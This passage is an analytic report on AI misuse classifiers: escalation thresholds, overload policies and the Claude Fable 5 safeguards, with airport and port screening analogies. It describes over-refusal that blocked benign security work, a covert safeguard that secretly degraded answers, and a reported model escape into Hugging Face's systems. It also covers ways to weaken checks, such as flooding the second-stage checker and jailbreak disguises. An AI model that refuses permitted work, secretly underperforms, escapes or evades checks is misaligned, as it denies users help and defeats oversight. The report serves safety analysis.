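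Lee and Jacobson found that intensively screening all passengers made an airport less secure because it overtaxed screening resources, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Risk-based passenger screening could make air travel safer*.

#### Filling an idle lane

Capacity for thorough screening can also go unused. Nie, Parab and colleagues (2012), in *Simulation-based Selectee Lane queueing design for passenger checkpoint screening*, studied US airports with a normal lane and a more thorough lane for selected passengers. Some airports selected so few passengers that the thorough lane often stood idle.

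They proposed sending other passengers there based on their risk class and how many people were already in the lane. For example, an airport might send medium-risk passengers to an empty lane, but only high-risk passengers once five people are waiting. In a case study using arrival patterns from a medium-sized airport, this raised the probability of a true alarm by 4.75% over current practice. A simpler version of the method had a relative gain of more than 4%, which would raise a detection rate of 80% to about 83%. Nie and colleagues then searched for better rules by simulation and found some that both improved detection and shortened time in the system.

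The gain is modest, but it required no new equipment. An AI provider with enough servers for its busiest hour will have idle ones at night, and could use them to check exchanges that score just below the usual threshold.

### Two container terminals

The best evidence on congestion comes from Bakshi, Flynn and Gans's *Estimating the Operational Impact of Container Inspections at International Ports* (2011). They obtained records of more than 900,000 container movements over one month at two of the world's largest terminals, simulated inspections using the real arrival and departure times, and counted how many containers would have missed their ships.

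The first scheme was the US policy at the time, which used shipping documents to target about 5% of containers bound for the United States. Each inspection took 20 minutes on average, and the port had 24 hours to finish it before loading. With one inspection station at Terminal A, the results were:

| Share of US-bound containers inspected | Inspected containers that miss their ship |
|---|---|
| 4% | Almost none |
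| 5% | 16.2% |
| 7% | Over 99% |

At a 5% inspection rate, the delayed containers were nearly seven hours late on average. Terminal B handled more US-bound cargo and reached its limit sooner. Nearly all of its inspected containers were late at a rate of only 2%. A second station doubled the rate each terminal could handle. Inspecting the most urgent containers first made little difference, because it changes which containers wait without adding capacity.

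The second scheme scanned every container, whatever its destination, as it entered the terminal. A truck drove through a radiation detector and an X-ray machine in 25 seconds. The researchers assumed that the detector would give an alarm for 5% of containers and the X-ray for 1%, independently, so

1 − 0.95 × 0.99 = 5.95%

went to a second scan that took 90 seconds. One station can do 40 such scans an hour, enough for about 670 arrivals. The terminals received 500 to 600 an hour on average, and the queue for the second scan at Terminal A averaged only about two containers.

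The quick scheme, a lightweight check of every container, cost about $3 per container, including the second scans. The targeted scheme, a slow check of a few containers, cost about $109 for each one inspected and caused more delay. These results support the basic design of an AI cascade.

The result depends on the quick scan being automatic. In early trials, officers read the images themselves and a scan took three to five minutes. The researchers had no public data on how many threats either scheme would miss, so they relied on expert judgement that the quick scheme would miss no more than the other.

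Arrivals at the terminals varied up to fivefold from one hour to the next. Bakshi and colleagues warn that formulas that assume a constant arrival rate may not capture such congestion. With four lanes at the gate of Terminal A, the queue for the first scan averaged less than one truck but once reached 145. Avoiding queues entirely would take about twice the capacity needed for the average load.

The worked case has the same limitation, because real AI traffic rises and falls during the day. A provider can smooth out some of this variation by postponing work that nobody is waiting for, such as large batches of documents. The terminals could similarly give trucks appointments.

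### Letting the threshold follow the queue

The airport studies suggest that an escalation threshold should change with the length of the queue. This also follows from the general rule for escalation, because the threshold λ depends on how scarce capacity is. An extra check delays nobody when servers are idle, but it delays every exchange behind it when the queue is long.

Suppose traffic in the worked case rises by 20% to 12,000 exchanges a second. The 230 servers can then keep up only if the escalation rate falls below 4.8%, so the provider would have to stop escalating about 13% of the exchanges it normally escalates. If it ranks exchanges well, these will be the ones where a second check is least likely to help.

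Computer systems outside misuse screening already work this way. *PACE* (2026) describes a dialogue system that chooses between light and heavy processing, using thresholds that depend on recent delays (weighted 0.7) and the arrival rate (weighted 0.3). The arrival rate gives an earlier warning of a burst, but delay is closer to what users notice.

The adjustment can be large. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) tests a system that repairs software faults and escalates doubtful repairs to staff. When the load on staff rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the share of cases it escalated fell from 27.8% to 2.8%. A misuse check that behaved this way would apply a much weaker standard at busy times.

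An adversary could wait for such a time, perhaps the daily peak or the launch of a popular product, or create one by filling the second stage's spare servers. The worked case has only ten. Filling them takes 25 extra escalated exchanges a second if each check lasts 0.4 seconds, but only 2.5 a second if the adversary sends long conversations that take 4 seconds each to check. The exchanges can be harmless, such as innocent questions about poisons, as long as the first stage escalates them.

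A moving threshold limits the damage, since it exempts only exchanges that score between the normal threshold and the raised one. A provider can limit it further in three ways:

- It can set a ceiling on the threshold, so that exchanges with high scores or very severe possible harms always get the second check.
- It can put those exchanges at the front of the queue. If they make up 1% of traffic in the worked case, they need only about 40 of the 230 servers and would hardly wait, even during an overload.
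- It can cap how much second-stage time one account may use, although an adversary with many accounts could get around this.

No AI provider appears to have published how its escalation threshold responds to load, so it is unclear whether this weakness exists in practice.

### When the check runs

The same check can cause a noticeable delay or none at all, depending on when it runs.

| Timing | Delay for the user | Harm it can still prevent |
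|---|---|---|
| Before the answer begins | The whole check, plus any queue | All of it, if the query reveals the danger |
| During the answer, with text held back | A pause before each batch of text appears | Everything in the batches not yet released |
| During the answer, with text shown at once | None | Only what comes after the flag |
| After the answer | None | Later misuse by the same user |

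A check that runs before the model answers covers only the query, so it can't catch a request whose danger becomes clear only in the response. Anthropic's exchange classifier avoids this by evaluating both the query and the response.

Cloud companies let customers choose whether to hold text back while it is checked. By default, Amazon's service holds each batch until the check finishes, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. In the faster mode, users get the text immediately but may see harmful content before the check catches it. In 2024, Microsoft's *Content filtering* described a similar option that guaranteed a signal within about 1,000 characters of the violation. That is more than 150 words, enough for an important step in a set of dangerous instructions. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* recommends the faster mode only for low-risk uses.

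OpenAI chose the safer approach for its biology safeguards on GPT-5. *Exstill* reports that the second check determines whether a response can be shown, and that the system also scans the model's calls to outside tools. Early checks are especially important for tool calls, because a provider can stop a paragraph halfway through but may be unable to recall an email.

Holding text back adds little delay on average. In the worked case, an escalated exchange spends about 0.42 seconds in the second stage, including the wait. If the provider holds the text for that long before releasing it, the second stage doesn't delay the other 94.5% of users, and the average delay over all users is about 23 milliseconds.

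*HE-Guardrail* (2026) found that running checks alongside the model added no delay. However, its system worked on encrypted text and released each response only when it was complete, so every check had plenty of time to finish. The checks still used computing power and memory on a second processor.

Checking every token adds a delay that grows with the length of the answer. *ADTGuard* (2026) adds about 2.3 milliseconds per token, or just over a second for a 500-token answer. Because the delay is spread over the whole answer, users may notice it less than a one-second pause at the start.

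Checks that run after the model has answered, such as Anthropic's self-assessment, can take as long as necessary and can be run when demand is low. Because the user may already have the answer, these checks are better suited to misuse that builds up over many exchanges than to a single answer that could do serious harm.

### When the second stage is overloaded

If checks can't finish in time, the provider has to let exchanges through unchecked, refuse them, delay them, or send them to a weaker model. In the worked case with 20% extra traffic and an unchanged threshold, 85 escalated exchanges a second exceed the second stage's capacity.

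Letting unchecked exchanges through keeps the service running. On Microsoft's Azure cloud service, a request "still completes without content filtering" if the filter is down or too slow, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, and the response includes an error message that the customer's software can detect. The filter's standard categories are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, where one missed exchange usually does less damage than help with a weapon would. But the policy gives users who want to evade the filter a reason to slow it down. With 85 of every 660 escalated exchanges going unchecked, a user who kept resending a query would get past the second stage after about eight attempts on average.

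Refusing the excess removes that reward. *SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling AI agents, requires this for actions that need human approval. If nobody can review an action in time, the system must treat it as denied, because allowing it would disable the check under load. *SARC* also notes that a stable queue may still be too slow, because a reviewer's decision is useless if it arrives after the action can no longer be reversed.

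People are much slower than automated checks. If the provider in the worked case flagged 0.05% of exchanges, as Anthropic's system does, and reviewers had to approve each one, they would receive five a second. At two minutes each, that would keep 600 reviewers busy at all times.

Refusing the excess 85 exchanges a second would turn away 0.7% of all traffic, about 14 times the normal refusal rate. If 1 in 100,000 exchanges is harmful, as in the earlier example, at most 1 in 5,500 escalated exchanges is harmful. At that base rate, refusing the excess is worthwhile only if a missed harmful exchange does at least 5,500 times as much damage as a wrongful refusal. That is plausible for biological weapons but not for insults. Refusing the excess also lets an adversary deny service to legitimate users by flooding the second stage.

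Delay works for short bursts of traffic. Most users would rather wait an extra second than be refused, and the wait doesn't help an adversary. But the queue in the worked case grows by 85 exchanges every second, so after ten minutes the wait is about a minute and a half. A provider that uses delay needs a time limit and another policy for exchanges that reach it.

A weaker model can immediately answer exchanges that the provider hasn't had time to judge. Anthropic uses the same fallback for blocked biology queries. This fallback limits the harm to whatever the weaker model could help with, and legitimate users still get an answer. However, the provider needs spare capacity on that model, and the answer may be too poor for difficult work.

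The best choice therefore depends on the type of misuse. A provider could delay all escalated exchanges for up to a second, then refuse those that might involve weapons, send other technical questions to a weaker model, and allow those where a miss would do little harm. The first stage would have to identify the type of misuse, perhaps with a topic filter, as well as give a score.

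## What happens to a flagged query

Once a cascade has flagged a query, the provider has four main options:

- It can refuse to answer.
- It can fall back to a less capable model.
- It can answer normally but record the exchange for review.
- It can suspend the user's account.

Some of these cost a harmless user much more than others, so each needs its own threshold.

### When to act

Let *p* be the probability that an exchange is harmful, *c* the cost of wrongly acting on a harmless exchange, and *L* the loss from missing a harmful one. The expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*)*c*, and the expected cost of doing nothing is *pL*. The provider should therefore act when

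*p* > *c*/(*c* + *L*)

Suppose a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, so that *L* is 1,000 and *c* is 1. The threshold is then 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, and the provider accepts 1,000 wrongful refusals to stop one harmful exchange. A milder response justifies flagging more queries. If a fallback answer does a harmless user only a fifth as much harm as a refusal, *c* is 0.2 and the threshold drops to about 0.02%, or 5,000 harmless exchanges flagged for each harmful one.

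This is why a system can be worth running even if most of its flags are wrong. In the earlier example of a provider with 10 million exchanges a day, at most 2% of flags were right, but 2% is still 20 times the refusal threshold of 0.1%. However, the threshold applies to each exchange separately, and the least suspicious flagged exchanges could fall below it even when the average is 2%.

A weaker model may still give some harmful help, so for fallback, *L* should include only the harm that switching models prevents. If switching prevents 90% of the harm, the threshold rises only slightly, from 0.020% to 0.022%. But if it prevents less than a fifth, the threshold for fallback is higher than the one for refusal, and the milder response no longer justifies flagging more queries.

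A provider can also use both fallback and refusal. With the 90% figure, it should answer normally below 0.022%, fall back to the weaker model between 0.022% and about 0.8%, and refuse above that, where the harm the weaker model could still do outweighs the extra loss from a refusal.

Recording an exchange takes away some of the user's privacy but doesn't interrupt their work, and it can prevent only later misuse. Suspension is the most severe response. If losing an account is 100 times as bad for a harmless user as a refusal, the threshold for suspension is about 9%, and a single flag will rarely be enough to meet it.

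### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is the best-documented case of large-scale fallback. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026 alongside Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, which only vetted partners could use. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable 5's classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice.

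Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus 4.8 was far better for the user than a refusal. It used this milder response to justify very broad checks, which sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. It also began keeping all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests.

The company reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The share of queries may differ, because a session can contain many queries. If every session had ten, for example, safeguards that triggered in 5% of sessions could have flagged between 0.5% of queries (one per affected session) and 5% (all queries in those sessions). The figure therefore can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's production-grade cascade refused.

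An average also doesn't show how much fallback rates differed between users, since a biologist would see fallbacks constantly and someone drafting contracts might never see one. Even the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback the day after launch, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, although the same question later got a normal answer.

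Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes a different default for developers who use the company's API. The API blocks a flagged request and returns the reason, and developers have to turn on fallback themselves.

### The hidden safeguard

The system card also disclosed a safeguard that the launch announcement left out. It covered requests for help developing the most advanced language models, such as building training systems or designing specialised chips. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would deliberately make the answers less useful without telling the user.

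The original text, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, lists three ways Anthropic could do this: changing the user's prompt, altering the model's activations while it worked, or slightly adjusting its weights. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Unlike the 5% figure, the 0.03% is a share of traffic.

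AI researchers and policy experts began objecting within hours. Late on 10 June, Anthropic announced that flagged requests of this kind would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and revised the system card the next day. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize," a spokesperson told Goldman (2026) for *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

#### The case for hiding it

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's statement on why it used a hidden safeguard. The company said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, and that building one takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with very few false positives.

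The argument has some force, because users who can see a fallback learn from every attempt whether the classifier fired, and can reword the request until it doesn't. To stop this, the provider has to block many similar but harmless requests. Hiding the fallback makes the classifier's limits harder to find, so the provider can block fewer requests. Anthropic was especially worried about developers already willing to break its terms of service, who would have had a strong reason to probe the classifier.

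#### The case against

A hidden safeguard may produce fewer false positives, but each one does more damage. A user who sees a fallback notice can rephrase the question or use another model, while one who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may build on it for days. If the weakened answer does a harmless user five times as much damage as a refusal, the threshold for acting rises to about 0.5%, or 25 times the threshold for visible fallback.

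Hiding the safeguard also affects people whose requests it never touches, because they can't tell whether a poor answer is a mistake or deliberate. At 0.03% of traffic, there are about 3,300 unaffected queries for every affected one. If the doubt harms each of those users a thousandth as much as a refusal would, it adds the harm of about 3.3 refusals for every query the safeguard weakens. Narrow targeting doesn't reduce this harm, since all users still have the doubt.

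Many critics objected on these grounds. Nathan Lambert, who develops openly available models, wrote in Interconnects that a model that secretly becomes less intelligent is "categorically misaligned". Lambert accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use the visible filters for cybersecurity and biology, but asked why AI research didn't have a visible filter too. Understanding AI also reports a worry that the policy would stop academic researchers from measuring the model's abilities reliably.

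Other critics objected to the restriction itself, which remained after the switch to visible fallback. Goldman reports that Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own AI research while hindering everyone else's. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the category.

Later evidence weakens the case for hiding the safeguard. By September 2026, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* listed the development of advanced language models among the categories with the lowest false positive rates, even though that safeguard was now visible. Anthropic doesn't give the rates, and by then it had had about three months to improve the classifier. But it evidently didn't have to accept more false positives there than in cybersecurity to make the safeguard visible. The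 main benefit of hiding it may have been an earlier launch.

### Suspension and return

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

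The government had acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

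This would be hard to justify by the direct harm alone. An attacker who can get the same help from another model gains little from Fable 5, so *L* would be close to zero. But this miss had led to a suspension that cut off every user for more than two weeks, so a provider's estimate of *L* may have to include how governments and the public will react, as well as what an attacker could do.

### The safety margin

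Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it calls this band of requests a safety margin. For Fable 5's first release in June, Anthropic made the margin much larger than at any earlier launch. The classifier it added for the model's return further increased the number of false positives.

A margin helps against jailbreaks as well as ordinary classifier errors. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 10, those above 6 are dangerous, and a certain disguise lowers any request's score by 2. If the classifier blocks only scores above 6, a dangerous request that would normally score 7 gets a 5 and passes. Lowering the threshold to 4 blocks that request. The disguise then works only for requests that would have scored 6 or less, which aren't dangerous. However, the classifier also blocks harmless, undisguised requests that score between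 4 and 6.

Anthropic puts the jailbreaks reported by the end of June in this minor category because they gave access to behaviour inside the margin but not to anything seriously harmful. In the example, a stronger disguise that lowered scores by 4 would still let the dangerous request through.

### Four kinds of cyber use

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published the categories that its cybersecurity classifiers are meant to separate. Two of them are "dual use", meaning they cover things that both attackers and defenders do.

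| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, sabotaging power or water systems, hiding from security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, testing a company's defences by attacking them, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models can | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
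| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from false positives |

In the high-risk category, the difference between an attacker and a defender is usually who is asking and whether they have permission, which a classifier often can't determine from the text. Anthropic therefore plans to block these requests until it has better ways to allow access only to people it knows are legitimate.

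The rule for finding vulnerabilities follows from the idea that *L* depends on what an attacker could get elsewhere. The rule is hard to apply because a classifier would have to estimate how hard a vulnerability is to find and what competing models can do. The answer also changes whenever a competitor releases a better model.

Anthropic later adopted a simpler rule, first for Opus 5 and then for Fable 5.1. These models are allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, the form in which users usually receive software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains that defenders are more likely to have the source code. A classifier can usually distinguish the two, so this rule should be much easier to apply consistently. It will still block some defenders who have only the compiled program.

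### What false positives cost users

Security professionals object most strongly to false positives. Bianco (2026) argues in *The safety penalty*, an article for Cisco's security research group Talos, that whenever a model refuses a task, such as unscrambling malware or explaining how an exploit works, an analyst has to go back to doing it by hand, possibly during an attack.

Bianco describes how an OpenAI model escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, but the model refused. The company lost time switching to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights and fewer restrictions. Bianco points out that most organisations, which don't host such models themselves, couldn't have switched so easily.

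This is a single incident, and Bianco doesn't say which model refused, so it isn't evidence about Fable 5 in particular. But Anthropic lists incident response and malware analysis as benign, so blocking them would be an error by its own standards. On its help page, Anthropic tells Fable 5 and 5.1 users to expect "high fallback rates" even on routine cybersecurity tasks.

Bianco also argues that attackers face no such penalty, because they can use the less restricted models. This is a good argument against blocking anything those models can do, since a block would slow defenders without stopping attackers. The argument is much weaker for abilities that only the best closed models have. Bianco thinks the less restricted models have mostly caught up in reasoning, but Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

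Fallback reduces the cost of a false positive, but perhaps not to a fifth of the cost of a refusal. Three details of how Anthropic's system works can raise it:

- After a fallback, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. If the original request is still in the conversation, the classifier may flag it again.
- The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user can trigger a fallback with text they didn't write.
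- Opus has safeguards of its own, so the weaker model may refuse as well.

Anthropic also charges users for some blocked requests, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. The charge applies when a classifier for biology, distillation or advanced language models blocks a request before the answer begins. Anthropic doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at that point, and it explains that false positive rates are lowest in the categories it charges for. Charging makes each trial run more expensive for an adversary, but it raises *c* for anyone who gets a false positive.

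Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when independent testers counted blocked questions as failures, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The drop implies that the classifiers blocked roughly two in five questions. Many of these exam questions are about biology and chemistry, so the result shows how broadly the classifiers blocked questions in those subjects rather than how often they blocked ordinary users' queries.

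The same article gives results for Agents' Last Exam, a set of tasks for AI agents. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% on tasks that fell back to Opus 4.8, for a combined 22.0%. If the combined figure is a simple average over tasks, about 15% of them fell back. That is three times the reported ceiling for sessions, although the tasks may be harder and more technical than typical use. The difference in pass rates doesn't measure the effect of fallback on performance, because the two groups contained different tasks.

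### Retuning the biology classifier

After retraining its biology classifier in August 2026, Anthropic reported 85% fewer biology fallbacks across its products. The figure is not a share of sessions or queries, and it excludes fallbacks in other subjects. If biology had accounted for half of all fallbacks, for example, the total would have fallen by about 42%.

The update mainly helps students, clinicians and people with everyday questions, such as what a lab result means. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, now to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 therefore isn't yet usable for professional biology research, so the update may have helped least the researchers whom the original classifier affected most.

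Anthropic defends the classifier's original breadth by saying that a more precise one would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. The broad classifier did let most users get the model sooner. Opus 4.8 answered most of biologists' questions, as it could have without Fable 5, so their main losses were the interruptions and the wait for a better model.

### The current models

Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, still had a wide safety margin. In Anthropic's tests, it blocked far fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5. Its classifiers flagged essentially all the examples in a test set of harmful cybersecurity requests. This is better evidence than the biology announcement provides, because it covers both harmless requests that are blocked and harmful ones that are missed. However, because the classifiers caught almost everything in the harmful set, the result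 can't show whether they have become slightly easier to evade.

The same system card offers some evidence that fallback limits harm. Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's tests of hacking ability because the classifiers fired consistently throughout. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 does. This conclusion depends on the classifiers firing, so it doesn't cover an attacker with a working jailbreak.

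Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, keeps the same basic arrangement. In most Claude applications, flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests go to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Developers using the API must still set up fallback themselves. Security teams and life scientists can apply for less restrictive safeguards through the verification programmes that Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes.

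Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for most everyday work, now has similar safeguards. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* gives the current rules:

| Subject of the flagged request | What Opus 5.5 does |
|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity, such as writing exploits | Falls back to Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology, such as virology or toxicology | Falls back to Opus 5 |
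| Development of the most advanced language models | Falls back to Opus 5 |
| Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning | Blocks the request |

Opus 5 doesn't fall back on biology questions, because Anthropic judges it less capable than Fable 5 at the long research projects that could create serious risks. Opus 5.5 is more capable, so Anthropic gave it classifiers similar to Fable 5's. This fits the threshold formula, in which a more capable model has a larger *L* and so a lower threshold for acting.

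With all of these fallbacks, the user sees a notice, and a label on each answer shows which model wrote it. Users can turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or send it to a weaker model.

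## Scoring people, cargo and accounts by risk

An attacker and a defender can ask for an exploit in the same words, so a provider may screen requests better if it also considers who is asking, as airports and customs agencies have done for decades.

Knowing the sender changes the probability that the provider starts from:

odds that the exchange is harmful = odds for that type of sender × *k*

Here *k* is how many times more common such a request is among harmful exchanges than among harmless ones. Suppose *k* is 20, and that 1 in 1,000 exchanges about security is harmful when the account is unknown, but only 1 in 100,000 when it belongs to a verified professional. The same request then has about a 2% chance of being harmful from the unknown account and a 0.02% chance from the professional. With the 0.1% refusal threshold from the earlier example, the provider should refuse the unknown account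 and answer the professional.

This calculation depends heavily on the two starting figures, which are very hard to measure. The history of passenger scoring in the United States shows why.

### Four systems for scoring passengers

| System | What went in | What changed for the passenger |
|---|---|---|
| CAPPS, from 1998 | Details from the ticket purchase | Airlines screened selectees' checked bags for explosives, or held them until the selectee boarded |
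| CAPPS II, cancelled in 2004 | Name, address, phone number and date of birth, for comparison with commercial and government databases | Nothing, because it never came into use |
| Secure Flight, the replacement | Name, date of birth and sex, for comparison with watch lists, and later other risk information | Ordinary screening, a fuller search or a ban from the flight |
| PreCheck, from 2011 | For most members, an application, fingerprints and a background check | A faster lane with a lighter search |

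The computer-aided passenger prescreening system (CAPPS) was intended partly to remove human bias from the choice of whom to search. The exact inputs are secret, but INFORMS cites press reports that they included demographic information, frequent flyer status and how the passenger bought the ticket.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress required explosives screening of all checked bags (Congressional Research Service, 2004). Passengers flagged by the risk score then received the same baggage check as everyone else, so the score lost its main purpose. The government spent several billion dollars on scanners before anyone had systematically analysed the new policy.

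The TSA returned to scoring with CAPPS II, which would have used commercial data to confirm each passenger's identity before estimating their risk. In February 2004, GAO reported that the TSA had fully addressed only one of the eight issues Congress had told it to resolve. The TSA cancelled the system that July over privacy concerns, after spending $100 million on it.

Secure Flight kept the idea of risk classes but relied mainly on watch lists. It also moved the job of comparing names with those lists from the airlines to the TSA.

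PreCheck, by contrast, identifies people who need less screening. Members keep their belts and light jackets on and leave laptops in their bags, but the TSA still screens them and their belongings. An earlier pilot, the Registered Traveler Program, also offered a faster lane in return for a background check and biometric data. Barnett (2003), as summarised by INFORMS, warned that at worst such a programme would make screening more efficient without making it better at identifying terrorists.

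### What CAPPS did on 11 September

CAPPS selected 10 of the 19 hijackers, according to the 9/11 Commission. But that count appears to include two brothers whom an airline employee selected at check-in, partly because one had no photo identification, and Mohamed Atta, whom the system apparently selected at random. That leaves seven of the 19, or 37%, whom the risk profile itself selected.

The 9/11 Commission found that selection had only one consequence for the five hijackers of American Airlines Flight 77, which was that the airline held their checked bags until they had boarded. That precaution works only against a bomber who doesn't intend to die on the plane.

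The hijackers reached the aircraft through the passenger checkpoints, so the Commission's *Staff Statement 3* treats checked-baggage screening as irrelevant to the plot. CAPPS picked out some of the attackers, but the extra check applied to their checked bags. The system also could not select anyone who travelled with only hand luggage, as SecurityInfoWatch's *17 Years of Inquiries* points out.

### Good scores need good searches

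The share of attackers that such a system stops is

*s* × *d*₁ + (1 − *s*) × *d*₀

where *s* is the share of attackers whom the score selects, *d*₁ is the detection rate of the fuller search and *d*₀ is that of the ordinary one. On 11 September the fuller search was no better at finding weapons carried by hand, so *d*₁ was equal to *d*₀ and the value of *s* didn't matter.

Suppose the score selects 30% of attackers, the fuller search catches 80% of those it examines and the ordinary search catches 40%. The system then stops 52% of attackers. Raising each figure by 10 percentage points has a different effect:

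| Improvement | Attackers stopped |
|---|---|
| Fuller search catches 90% | 55% |
| Score selects 40% of attackers | 56% |
| Ordinary search catches 50% | 59% |

The ordinary search matters most here because most attackers go through it. Martonosi (2005), in *An Operations Research Approach to Aviation Security*, used a more detailed model and similarly concluded that the underlying screening process mattered more than the prescreening system.

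McLay and colleagues (2005) found that when an airport selects only a small share of passengers, the accuracy of the score matters more than the quality of the devices used on selectees' bags. This is consistent with the example, because they compared the score with the fuller search, not with the ordinary one. The example gives the same ranking for that comparison, since a better device for selectees can't help with attackers who are never selected.

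Covert tests suggest that airport searches have been weak. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security had carried fake weapons or explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. One tester set off an alarm, but the officer who then patted them down missed a fake explosive taped to their back. If every search caught only 3 items in 70, a risk score that sent every attacker to be searched would still lead to only about 4% of them being stopped.

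Scoring can also lead screeners to trust the wrong person. In March 2015, the department's inspector general reported that Secure Flight had cleared a notorious felon, a former member of a domestic terrorist group, for PreCheck. An officer recognised the traveller from news coverage, but a supervisor allowed them to use the faster lane anyway. The traveller may have posed no threat, but the score evidently didn't reflect widely known information.

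### Who measures the score

In 2014, GAO found that the TSA lacked timely and reliable information on how often Secure Flight matched passengers incorrectly. Checkpoint staff also sometimes gave passengers the wrong level of screening, so a passenger could be scored correctly and still get the wrong search. The TSA didn't know how common these checkpoint errors were either.

The US customs service had a similar problem with its Automated Targeting System, the software that scores shipping containers. GAO told Congress in 2006 that the service lacked the controls to give reasonable assurance that the software was picking out the riskiest containers. In 2012, GAO was still recommending regular assessments. The lack of data also weakens the port models, because Wein and colleagues had to guess how often the software would flag a weapon.

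#### Why rare attacks make a score so hard to test

Suppose that seven of the 708 million passengers whom US airports screened in 2015 were attackers, and that a risk score selected 5% of passengers, or about 35 million, for a search. A perfect score would select all seven attackers, or 1 for every 5 million passengers searched. A score no better than chance would select 0.35 attackers on average, or 1 for every 100 million. Almost every search would find nothing in either case, so checkpoint staff couldn't tell from their searches whether the score worked.

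The airport would also learn little about its misses, because it finds out that it has cleared an attacker only if the attack goes ahead or someone uncovers the plot another way. An attacker who passes through and then gives up looks like an ordinary passenger.

The hijackers are a rare but poor test of CAPPS. If CAPPS had scored 19 independent attackers and picked seven, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would run from 16% to 62%. The true uncertainty is larger because the hijackers belonged to one group, which had chosen and prepared its members together. INFORMS also notes that terrorists' past behaviour may not predict their future behaviour.

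Covert tests can't easily fill this gap. They work well for a physical search because the testers know what they are carrying. To test a score, the testers would have to invent a passenger who resembles a real attacker. They would rely on the same assumptions as the score's designers, so a high detection rate would mainly show that the two groups agree on what an attacker looks like.

A customs agency can instead test its risk score against more common offences, such as drug smuggling. This is useful if weapons smugglers use similar companies, routes and paperwork. But a group that plans to smuggle one weapon may have no criminal record and may choose a well-established shipper, so success against drugs is only weak evidence of success against weapons.

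### The case for scoring

The main argument for scoring is that it makes better use of expensive equipment. Virta and colleagues (2003) compared scanning every bag for explosives with scanning only the bags of passengers selected for extra screening. INFORMS reports that they found a much smaller gain in security per dollar from extending the scans to everyone than from scanning the selected passengers' bags.

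The reason is easiest to see per bag. If a score selects a share *q* of passengers and a share *s* of attackers, and everyone checks one bag, then

value of scanning a selectee's bag / value of scanning another bag = (*s*/*q*) / [(1 − *s*)/(1 − *q*)]

An airport that concentrates bag scans on passengers selected by a risk score can be only as sure of the benefit as it is of the score's accuracy. Suppose the score selects 5% of passengers and, like the CAPPS profile on 11 September, 37% of attackers. Scanning a selectee's bag is then about 11 times as valuable as scanning anyone else's. If the score selects only 5% of attackers, both scans are equally valuable and the airport gains nothing by concentrating on selectees.

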